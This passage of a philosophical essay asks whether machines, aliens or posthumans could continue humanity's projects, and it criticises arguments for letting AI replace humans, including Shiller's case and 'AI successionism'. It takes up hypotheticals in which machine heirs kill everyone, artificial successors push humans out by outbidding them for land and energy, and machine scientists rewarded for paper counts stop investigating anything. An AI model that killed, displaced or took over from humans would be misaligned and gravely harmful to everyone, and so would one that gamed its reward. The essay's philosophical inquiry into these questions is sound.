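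His reply is also about how we could know whether machines have experiences. It doesn't address what we would lose if they had none, so suppose we somehow knew they felt nothing.

A successor could complete some projects without having purposes of its own. A robot could finish a half-built bridge, and a probe launched before humans died out could still reach another star. But a weather station that went on recording temperatures after everyone had died would not be continuing meteorology, because nothing would be using the figures to answer a question. To continue an inquiry, a successor has to choose what to investigate and change its plans when the results are surprising. That requires purposes of some kind, though perhaps a machine could have them without feeling anything.

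Whether science also requires experience depends on its goal. If the goal is a true and complete theory, unfeeling machines could write one. But Knutzen takes the goal to be comprehension. Some people think of comprehension as an ability to explain, predict and answer new questions, and on that view a machine could comprehend nature without any inner life. Others think of it as the experience a student has when she suddenly sees why a proof works. If that experience is essential, unfeeling machines could write a complete theory of nature without comprehending it.

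Wolf's account of meaning, as Masny describes it, supports the same conclusion, because it requires a person to care about a worthwhile project as well as work on it. If caring involves feeling, then continuing our science could not make the machines' existence meaningful. It might still add meaning to the lives of the humans who began the work, since they did care. But we would no longer survive in Altshuler's sense, because he thinks our traces must lead to further *experiences*, and the machines would have none, even if they knew who had proved every theorem.

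### Five possible successors

The conditions apply to five successors as follows. The entries for the merged descendants and the archive readers are based on Levy's assumption that these successors are interested in human culture.

| Successor | Work depends on ours | Shares our goals | Understands our work | Knows about us | Has experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved posthumans | If our culture survives | Uncertain | If our culture survives | If our culture survives | Yes |
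| Merged human-alien descendants | In part | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aliens who read our archives | In part | In part | After much study | Yes | Yes |
| Aliens who reach the same physics independently | No | In physics | They know the physics, but not our work | No | Yes |
| Machines that extend our science but feel nothing | Yes | In science | As an ability | Yes | No |

Apart from merged descendants, evolved posthumans are the successors biologically closest to us, but this does little to guarantee that they could continue our projects. If they lost every library and started again, they would be Rediscoverers who happened to have human ancestors. If our culture reached them, they could continue both our goal-directed work and the conversation, which has no goal.

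These two ways of understanding humanity's projects lead to different conclusions about Levy's own cases. On a *telic reading*, successors have to bring a project closer to its goal. On a *conversation reading*, they have to respond to what people said and add something to it. Aliens who can travel between stars almost certainly know far more physics than we do, so our physics would be of little use to them. They might reach the goal of physics, but they wouldn't do so by continuing our attempt.

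Aliens would never have heard our songs or jokes, however much physics they knew. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* includes a story about the committee that chose music for the Voyager spacecraft. One member apparently suggested sending any aliens all of Bach, then decided that this would be bragging. The same worry about our rockets would be odd, since aliens might already know the physics behind them.

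So Levy's aliens fit the conversation reading much better than the telic one, at least in physics. Machines that began with our science and had no better source would be much more useful than the aliens to someone who wanted us to have contributed to the final theory.

On the conversation reading, successors must also be able to serve as an audience. Scheffler notes that people undertake many creative and scholarly projects with a real or imagined audience in mind. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that painting a marvellous picture could be enormously satisfying even if there would soon be nobody left to admire it. Altshuler imagines Frankfurt stranded with a quill on an island that will sink shortly after his death, before anyone finds it. He suspects that most people in that position would not bother to write a reply to Scheffler, however interesting they found the subject. If he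 is right, alien readers would give our writers a reason to write that unfeeling machines could not. Two such machines might produce excellent sentences by storing and answering each other's messages, but it is doubtful that they would be having a conversation.

The aliens who reach the same physics independently don't continue any project of ours on either reading. If they later found our libraries, they would already know our physics, so it couldn't help them and they still wouldn't be continuing it on the telic reading. But they could start responding to our poets, which would continue our poetry on the other reading.

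The merged descendants raise a further difficulty because two traditions might become one. Shkrob points out that his categories do not capture this kind of convergence. If two characteristics lead to the same descendant, each counts as preserved, even though the difference between them is gone. A song written ten generations after the merger might show the influence of both traditions without being recognisably human or alien. On the conversation reading, that seems to be a success, but it would disappoint someone who wanted distinctively *human* music to last.

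### How far goals can drift

Successors could become very unlike us through gradual change. Suppose each generation replaces 1 per cent of the original goals it has inherited with new ones. Parents and children would hardly notice the difference, but after 69 generations, or about 2,000 years, only half of our goals would be left. After about 460 generations, only 1 per cent would be left.

The final generation is still continuing our project if each generation only has to continue what the last one was doing, but not if it has to share most of *our* goals. In that case, the project ended at some point even though nobody did anything unusual. Shkrob's framework can trace such a chain of generations, but it does not settle whether the last one should count as continuing the project. He separates which descendants are *compatible* with what came before from which ones a governing process *recognises*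 as continuing it, and he deliberately proposes no rule for recognition.

He also shows that structure alone doesn't always determine which of two rivals is the successor. If two descendants are the same in every respect the description covers, any rule based on that description must treat them alike. This is a problem when only one can inherit, as with a person's name or a legal title, but more than one successor can continue a project. If a team of machine scientists split into two identical groups on two planets, both could continue our physics.

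How much value drift matters depends partly on why we want successors. If, as Handfield thinks, we want them mainly for the sake of our own attachments and projects, each generation has reason to want the next few to share its concerns, but little reason to mind if people 10,000 years later care about other things. But a project that takes 10,000 years needs more stable goals.

Knutzen argues that Scheffler's account weighs against too much change, because it begins with people's wish to preserve what they already value. He says a culture could meet the account's requirements without changing at all. Knutzen himself wants later generations to build on what they receive, which is impossible if nothing changes. So the project account needs a way to tell development from loss that doesn't rely on the amount of change.

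A better test is why the goals changed. Babylonian scribes tracked the planets partly to find out what the gods intended. Later astronomers used their records but gave up reading omens in the sky, and had good reason to, since the omens didn't work. An intelligent scribe with enough time and a patient teacher could have understood why. He might then have agreed that the astronomers were doing a better job of what he had been trying to do.

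Suppose that engineers reward each new generation of machine scientists for the number of papers it produces. After a hundred generations, the machines write millions of papers a day and investigate nothing. Each step was as small as the steps from omens to astronomy, but none of them happened because anybody had learned something about nature. The scribe's teacher could only teach him how the machines went wrong.

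People who choose what artificial heirs will inherit should want those heirs to be able to correct our goals, even though they might then abandon some we think important. If the Babylonians had built machines whose goals could never change, those machines might still be reading omens.

We may be unable to tell in advance whether distant successors will improve on our goals or merely lose them. *Posthuman Life* argues that we cannot anticipate how posthumans will assess the world, because they may not share our kind of subjectivity or morality. The Intrinsic Perspective claims that we cannot make moral judgements about inhuman futures. But there could still be a fact about whether our goals had been improved or lost. The scribe could not have predicted modern astronomy either, and he would have needed many lessons to understand it.

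This test works less well for art and conversation, where tastes often change without anyone learning that the old ones were mistaken, as when painters tire of landscapes. Successors could change almost everything about their culture on a telic reading, as long as they kept pursuing the goal for good reasons. A conversation reading would let them change the subject as often as they liked, provided each generation answered the one before. A dinner conversation that moves from the weather to the existence of God is still one conversation, but a guest who left early, hoping the others would settle her argument, may find that nobody mentioned it again.

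## Whether it would be right to let ourselves be replaced

On the project account, our extinction would be less bad if successors finished our physics or continued our poetry. Critics can object that if other beings could do our work as well as we do, humanity seems to be replaceable, like a bus driver whose shift anyone with a licence could take. Someone who accepted the account might even be encouraged to arrange the replacement.

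But causing a loss can be wrong even when the loss is small. If a man sells his neighbour's old car without asking and leaves a better one in the drive, the neighbour has lost very little and may even be pleased, but the man had no right to sell the car. The project account is only about how bad a world without humans would be, so it doesn't settle who may bring that world about.

The objection still has some force. If heirs would make up for most of the loss, the case against replacement is weaker, and even a modest benefit might outweigh it. Someone who expects the heirs to live much better than we do will think the benefit is large.

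### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues on this ground that we should make way for artificial creatures. His reasoning runs as follows.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose.
2. They will find it fairly easy to leave out the traits that make human lives go badly.
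3. We should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. The resources that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives.
5. So we should engineer our own extinction and devote those resources to them.

The first step assumes that these creatures would be conscious, so they could fall in love and enjoy mathematics. Shiller defends this assumption only briefly. He argues that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, we could build creatures that act just as we do, and we would then feel considerable pressure to think that they have experiences too. If they felt nothing, his argument would recommend replacing eight billion people with machines, none of which would be well off.

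For the second step, he points out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. We age, we want things we can't have, and we are cruel to each other, but designers could leave all this out of our successors.

Shiller calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle and defends it with the example of climate change. Most of us think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for a modest economic gain. Yet a different policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer from the warming will owe their existence to the policy that caused it. Our choice determines whether a better-off or a worse-off group of people will live, but it doesn't make anyone in the worse-off group worse off. If we have a duty not to choose the worse-off group, he argues, we must also have a reason to choose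 the better-off one.

Someone who accepts the neutrality intuition could partly agree with him, because she can still prefer that a couple who will have a child anyway have the one with the better life. She would have the same reason to prefer eight billion artificial creatures with welfare at 90 in place of eight billion humans with welfare at 50. But she would disagree with him if he treated the creatures' efficiency as a reason to create eighty billion of them, because she sees nothing good in the extra lives as such.

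Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do. He allows that people may have a right to bear children, and that a species which chose to continue might do nothing wrong. He also rules out force and suicide. He imagines that people would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each human generation would be much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

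### What the argument leaves out

Some people think our weaknesses give our lives depth, but Shiller replies that we could build heirs with weaknesses too. Even if a good life needs obstacles, it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of suffering or the ideal lifespan. Others would rather improve human beings. Shiller answers that our bodies were not made to be easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space.

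He also considers whether humans are worth keeping for variety, as pandas are. He answers that artificial creatures could vary much more than we do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities if necessary. A reader's comment under *Alignment and Succession* suggests why this may not satisfy everyone. The reader describes an engineered forest with handholds on the trees, peaches and walnuts to pick, and no mosquitoes, and thinks it would be wonderful but wouldn't want it to replace other forests. People can admire something new, and even judge it better, without wanting it to replace everything else.

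Shiller's argument is about welfare, so it applies to other animals as well as humans. In a footnote, Shiller says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, on which we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures. If all that matters is how well lives go, it would be better for a hillside to support artificial creatures with good lives than a deer that starves in winter.

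The same reasoning also applies without artificial creatures. Suppose people in one valley inherit a cheerfulness that people in the next valley lack, and land is scarce. The gloomier families would then do the good and decent thing if they stopped having children and left their farms to the others. Shiller could reply that they would be free to refuse. But most people would deny that the families had even a strong moral reason to die out, and if they are right, his third step is missing something.

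Shiller's argument leaves out what people have at stake besides their comfort. His principle applies only when we would sacrifice little, and he discusses that sacrifice mainly as anguish and loneliness, which the company of artificial offspring might prevent. But if Handfield is right, the last few generations would also lose whatever they gain from having later people continue their work. An android who plays cards with an old historian but takes no interest in history relieves her loneliness without continuing her work. So people's projects matter to Shiller's argument even if welfare is its only aim, because they help determine how much we would sacrifice.

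### If projects took the place of welfare

We could rewrite the argument's third step to be about projects. The argument would then be that we should greatly advance humanity's projects when we can do so without sacrificing much, that artificial heirs would advance them much further than we could, and that we should therefore hand over the Earth and die out.

Under the new version, blissful creatures who cared nothing for our work would no longer qualify as successors, but machines that extended our science without feeling anything might.

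Its conclusion is also harder to reach than Shiller's. In his version, the land that feeds humans could support happier beings instead. But machines doing science could use the theorems that humans prove. If machines discovered a thousand new theorems a day and humans discovered one, the total would be 1,001. Someone who cared only about mathematics would have a reason to build the machines, but no reason to remove the humans unless the humans used up something the machines needed.

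We have even less reason to leave a conversation, because it loses voices when people drop out. Levy himself thought it would be better for humanity to join the galactic conversation than for archaeologists only to recover our side of it.

Some projects can't survive a handover. Self-government is one, since a people that has spent centuries learning to run its own affairs doesn't succeed when a wise foreign governor takes over, however well he governs. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described how casually people in San Francisco now discuss a similar outcome for everyone. Someone building AI at one of the large companies told her that humanity would end up permanently ruled by a machine, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, reports that people in Silicon Valley have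 begun to use "handoverism" for the idea that humanity will, or should, give up control by choice. Humanity wouldn't die out in this future, and science might flourish, but people would no longer decide together what to do.

However, the project account doesn't always favour staying. If resources became so scarce that every human laboratory prevented the machines from building a hundred better ones, someone who cared about finishing physics would have some reason to want fewer humans. Levy's defenders should admit this, but they can add that it is one reason among many and must be weighed against what people are entitled to.

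### Why one person can't stand in for another

The philosopher Peter Singer calls a being "replaceable" if it can be permissible to kill it painlessly, provided that we also create another whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the first one's life would have. He thinks that animals without self-awareness and newborn babies are replaceable, but that persons are not, because they want to go on living. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, agrees that persons are not replaceable but thinks Singer's explanation fails.

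The legal philosopher Herbert Hart saw early on that if what matters is satisfying desires, we could kill one person who wants to live and create another who wants it just as much. Singer answered that a new desire is like a debt that satisfying it only pays off. Nobody makes himself thirsty because there is plenty of water to drink. McMahan objects that on this view, satisfying desires could never make a life good. At best it would bring us back to where we were before we wanted anything, and it would be better never to have been born.

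A defender of the project account faces a similar choice. She might say that an unfinished project is bad and that finishing it only removes that badness. This would explain why she wants successors to continue the projects we have begun but sees no need to create new ones. But then our ancestors would have done just as well never to start science. If finishing science is a positive good, as Knutzen thinks, then beginning and finishing a new project should be good too, and strangers with worthwhile projects could make up for our unfinished ones.

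She could adapt McMahan's solution to the problem about persons. He thinks we have a stronger reason to satisfy the interests of someone who exists than to produce the same benefits by creating someone new. If we could either save a woman of twenty, who would then live to eighty, or create a new person who would live to sixty, each choice would lead to sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we would have equally strong reasons for both. Similarly, she might hold that we have more reason to finish what people have begun than to start something equally good. Our own projects would then have priority, though enough good new ones could still outweigh them.

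McMahan holds that the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely her present mind is connected to her mind at that time. A newborn has few such connections, while an adult has plans, memories and a character that will last for years. Adults therefore have a much stronger interest in continuing to live, and killing one to create a slightly happier person would be wrong.

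Giving extra weight to the interests of existing people is not enough to protect humanity, because, as McMahan worries, large enough numbers of new people could outweigh them. If machines killed all eight billion of us to make room for a trillion heirs, there would be 125 heirs for each person killed. Even if an existing person's interests counted a hundred times as much as the same benefit to somebody new, the heirs' interests would outweigh ours. McMahan therefore adds constraints, which are moral limits on what we may do to people even for the sake of a better result. It is wrong to kill someone who has done nothing to make herself liable to be killed, however many others would benefit.

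McMahan doesn't think these constraints are absolute: replacing a person might be permissible in principle under extreme conditions, though never in practice. This concession seems safe when the choice is between one patient and a few possible children, but less so when advocates of replacement promise a quadrillion blissful minds, since it is hard to imagine a more extreme condition. Anyone who relies on McMahan here needs either a constraint that holds even against such numbers or good reason to doubt the promise.

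His view has another problem. He thinks that constraints protect someone more strongly the higher her moral status, which increases with her psychological capacities. He uses this to explain why persons have more protection than infants and animals. But machines with far greater capacities than ours might then have more protection than we do, and might see us roughly as we see sheep. To avoid this, McMahan could say that everyone above a certain level of capacity has the same protection, just as a brilliant adult has no more right to live than an ordinary one.

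### Pushing people out without killing them

McMahan is writing about killing, but Shiller doesn't propose killing anyone. If everyone freely chose to have artificial children, no one's interest in staying alive would be harmed. But a population can end in many ways that fall between murder and free choice. For example, a landlord might buy up a fishing village and raise the rents every year without evicting anyone. The young people leave, the school closes, and after forty years he owns a row of holiday homes. The villagers have a complaint against him even though he killed no one and broke no law.

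Artificial successors could push humanity out in much the same way. They might outbid us for land and energy until few people could afford children. Each couple's decision not to have children would be voluntary in a sense, and no single step would look like an attack. Under Finneron-Burns's test, the couples could object to any principle that let others make parenthood impossible for them. They would be objecting on their own behalf, so it doesn't matter that their unborn children can't object.

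Shiller accepts that we must not impose replacement on people who don't want it. This condition makes his conclusion almost impossible to carry out. Most people in Coleman and colleagues' surveys thought extinction would be bad, and many people want grandchildren. As long as a few million keep having children, humanity survives. Those who find the argument convincing may act on it themselves, but humanity as a whole can't engineer its own replacement unless some people decide for the rest.

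### Heirs who murder us

The hardest case for the project account is a successor that kills everyone and then resumes our work in physics, because it could still meet every condition for continuing the project.

One response is that murderers can't be heirs. Many legal systems won't let a man inherit from an aunt he has murdered, even if she left him everything in her will. But he loses only his right to her house, and is still her nephew. Likewise, a student who murders her professor and then proves his unfinished theorem has still proved it, though she has no right to the credit and we may wish that somebody else had done it.

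A more promising response is that the killers would not carry on all our projects. They could continue our number theory, but they would have ended medicine by killing its patants and democracy by killing the voters. Humans have also long tried, with mixed success, to settle disagreements without massacres, and successors who began with a massacre would not be continuing that effort. Their claim to continue our conversation would also be weak, because although they could still reply to what we had said, they would have killed everyone else taking part.

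The victims' wishes may also matter. Williams's composer wanted someone to finish her symphony, but she might not have wanted it finished by the pupil who poisoned her to get at the manuscript. If people want successors only if those successors treat them decently, then successors who murder them don't give them what they wanted. This helps explain why the case is so repellent, though it doesn't apply to a mathematician who wants the proof finished no matter what.

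None of these responses shows that heirs who murdered us would fail to continue our projects, and the project account doesn't need that result. In the heirs case, where radiation kills everyone, innocent machines would prove the same theorems. Unlike those machines, the murderers would have wronged eight billion people, but a theory of what is bad about the end of science can't be expected to explain that difference.

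### Siding with humans

People may refuse to step aside simply because they are human. Shiller expects this reaction but distrusts it, because attachment to our own kind also produces bias in favour of our own race or sex. He asks readers to put the reaction aside as far as they can.

Bernard Williams defends our attachment to our own species in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He denies that the universe has a point of view from which humans matter more or less than other creatures. Humans matter to each other, and he sees nothing shameful in that. He also doubts the comparison with racism. Racists usually feel obliged to invent facts about other people's intelligence or character, whereas people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for pulling a stranger out of a river.

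Williams then imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who have studied our history and concluded that their part of the universe would be better off without us. A human impressed by their reasoning might be tempted to help them. Williams thinks the question left for her is which side she is on.

This could strengthen the project account. Bennett treated his wish for humanity's story to continue as a mere personal preference. If Williams is right, we can have good reason to care about human work without a principle that aliens would accept. But this kind of loyalty also creates a problem for Levy's interbreeding case, because someone loyal to *Homo sapiens* may not be consoled by half-human descendants who carry on our projects.

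The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges the priority of humans. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), he and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Being made of silicon is not such a difference, and an artificial being could resemble us in every relevant way. It would then deserve the same consideration as a human. They add that we might owe such beings more than we owe human strangers, because we would have made them, much as parents owe more to their own children.

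If this is right, "they aren't human" is a poor reason to enslave artificial people or switch them off. But Schwitzgebel and Williams disagree less than they seem to. A father can accept that his neighbour's daughter matters just as much as his own and still pay only for his own daughter's piano lessons, but he can't steal the other girl's piano. Loyalty to humans may similarly allow us to keep our farms and parliaments, but not to mistreat artificial people.

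Giving artificial people the same standing as humans doesn't require humans to disappear, either. When two families of equal standing quarrel over land, we don't ask one of them to stop having children. Schwitzgebel's argument would support replacement only if we added that our successors matter *more* than we do, or that only the total amount of welfare counts.

### The argument over "AI successionism"

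Until recently, few people outside philosophy discussed this question. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026) describes a subculture of "AI successionists". By her account, they think AI is our rightful heir and that it would be wrong to hold it back, or even to align it with human values, though we might die out as a result. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended.

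The organiser, market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could spread the flame further, with kinds of bliss and moral value beyond anything we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Shapiro, who used to share this outlook, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that Faggella also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life.

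Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, appeals instead to a cosmic drive towards ever more intelligent systems. According to Vox, he describes his movement as having faith in that drive. In a post on 5 October, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, though he didn't quite say so.

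These arguments leave out whether successors would carry on humanity's work, just as nobody asks whether the main system carries on the bootloader's. The table shows what each argument probably implies about two kinds of successor: the happy Strangers, who have no science, and machines that extend our science but feel nothing.

| Who | What would justify replacement, or make up for it | Strangers? | Unfeeling machines? |
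|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Better lives | Yes | No |
| Faggella | More consciousness and new kinds of value | Perhaps | No |
| Verdon | The growth of intelligence | Probably not | Apparently yes |
| Levy | The continuation of our projects | No | For science, perhaps |

One person Samuel met did appeal to something like Levy's idea. A researcher at a major AI company told her that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But learning from humans isn't enough to continue their projects, just as a parrot can learn phrases from philosophers without carrying on their work. The machines would have to do something with what they learned.

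*Should The Future Be Human?* sets a higher standard for successors. It argues that being replaced by AIs would be more acceptable if they were conscious, if they were distinct individuals, and if they pursued art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these traits might develop whatever the AIs' goals were, since even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make them faster, but an interest in music might not. This view is closer to the project account than anything in the table except Levy's own, but it doesn't require successors to take up *our* art and science, so the Rediscoverers would meet the standard just as well.

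On 6 October, Torres (2026) objected to the label "AI successionism" in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, criticising both Samuel's report and an essay by the statistician Olle Häggström. Torres thinks the label hides a larger group who also want posthumans to take over, but who want to become those posthumans rather than build machines to displace humanity. They hope to merge with machines or copy their minds into computers. Torres fears that readers who hear only about the successionists will think everybody else in Silicon Valley wants to keep the human species.

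The group certainly exists. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. But Samuel's report does cover such people, including transhumanists at the same event who hoped to upload their minds, and a biologist who was eager to merge humans with AI and expected only a select few to make the transition.

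Torres also argues that nearly everyone who wants posthumans in effect favours extinction. Some say that humans and posthumans could live side by side, which Torres calls the coexistence view, as opposed to the replacement view. Torres finds coexistence totally implausible, because we would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how posthumans would behave. We can blame people for recklessly building a dangerous bridge without supposing that they want anyone to drown. Altman wrote in May that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. We may doubt him, but we would need more than Torres's prediction to show that he wants humanity gone.

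On the project account, whether our successors are uploaded humans or new machines matters less than Torres suggests. A machine with no human past might complete our work in physics, while an uploaded billionaire who spent ten thousand years in a simulated palace would continue almost none of our projects. The difference matters more to someone who sides with humans as Williams does, though it is hard to say how long a mind in a computer would remain one of us.

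Each side also offers a psychological explanation of the other's view. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build a technology they think may be disastrous feel a painful conflict, and that successionism is one of the ideas that relieve it, because it lets them see themselves as heroes of a good future. Shiller attributes resistance to replacement to people's bias in favor of their own existence. Both explanations may be correct, but people can have unflattering motives for believing something true, so neither explanation settles whether humanity should let itself be replaced.
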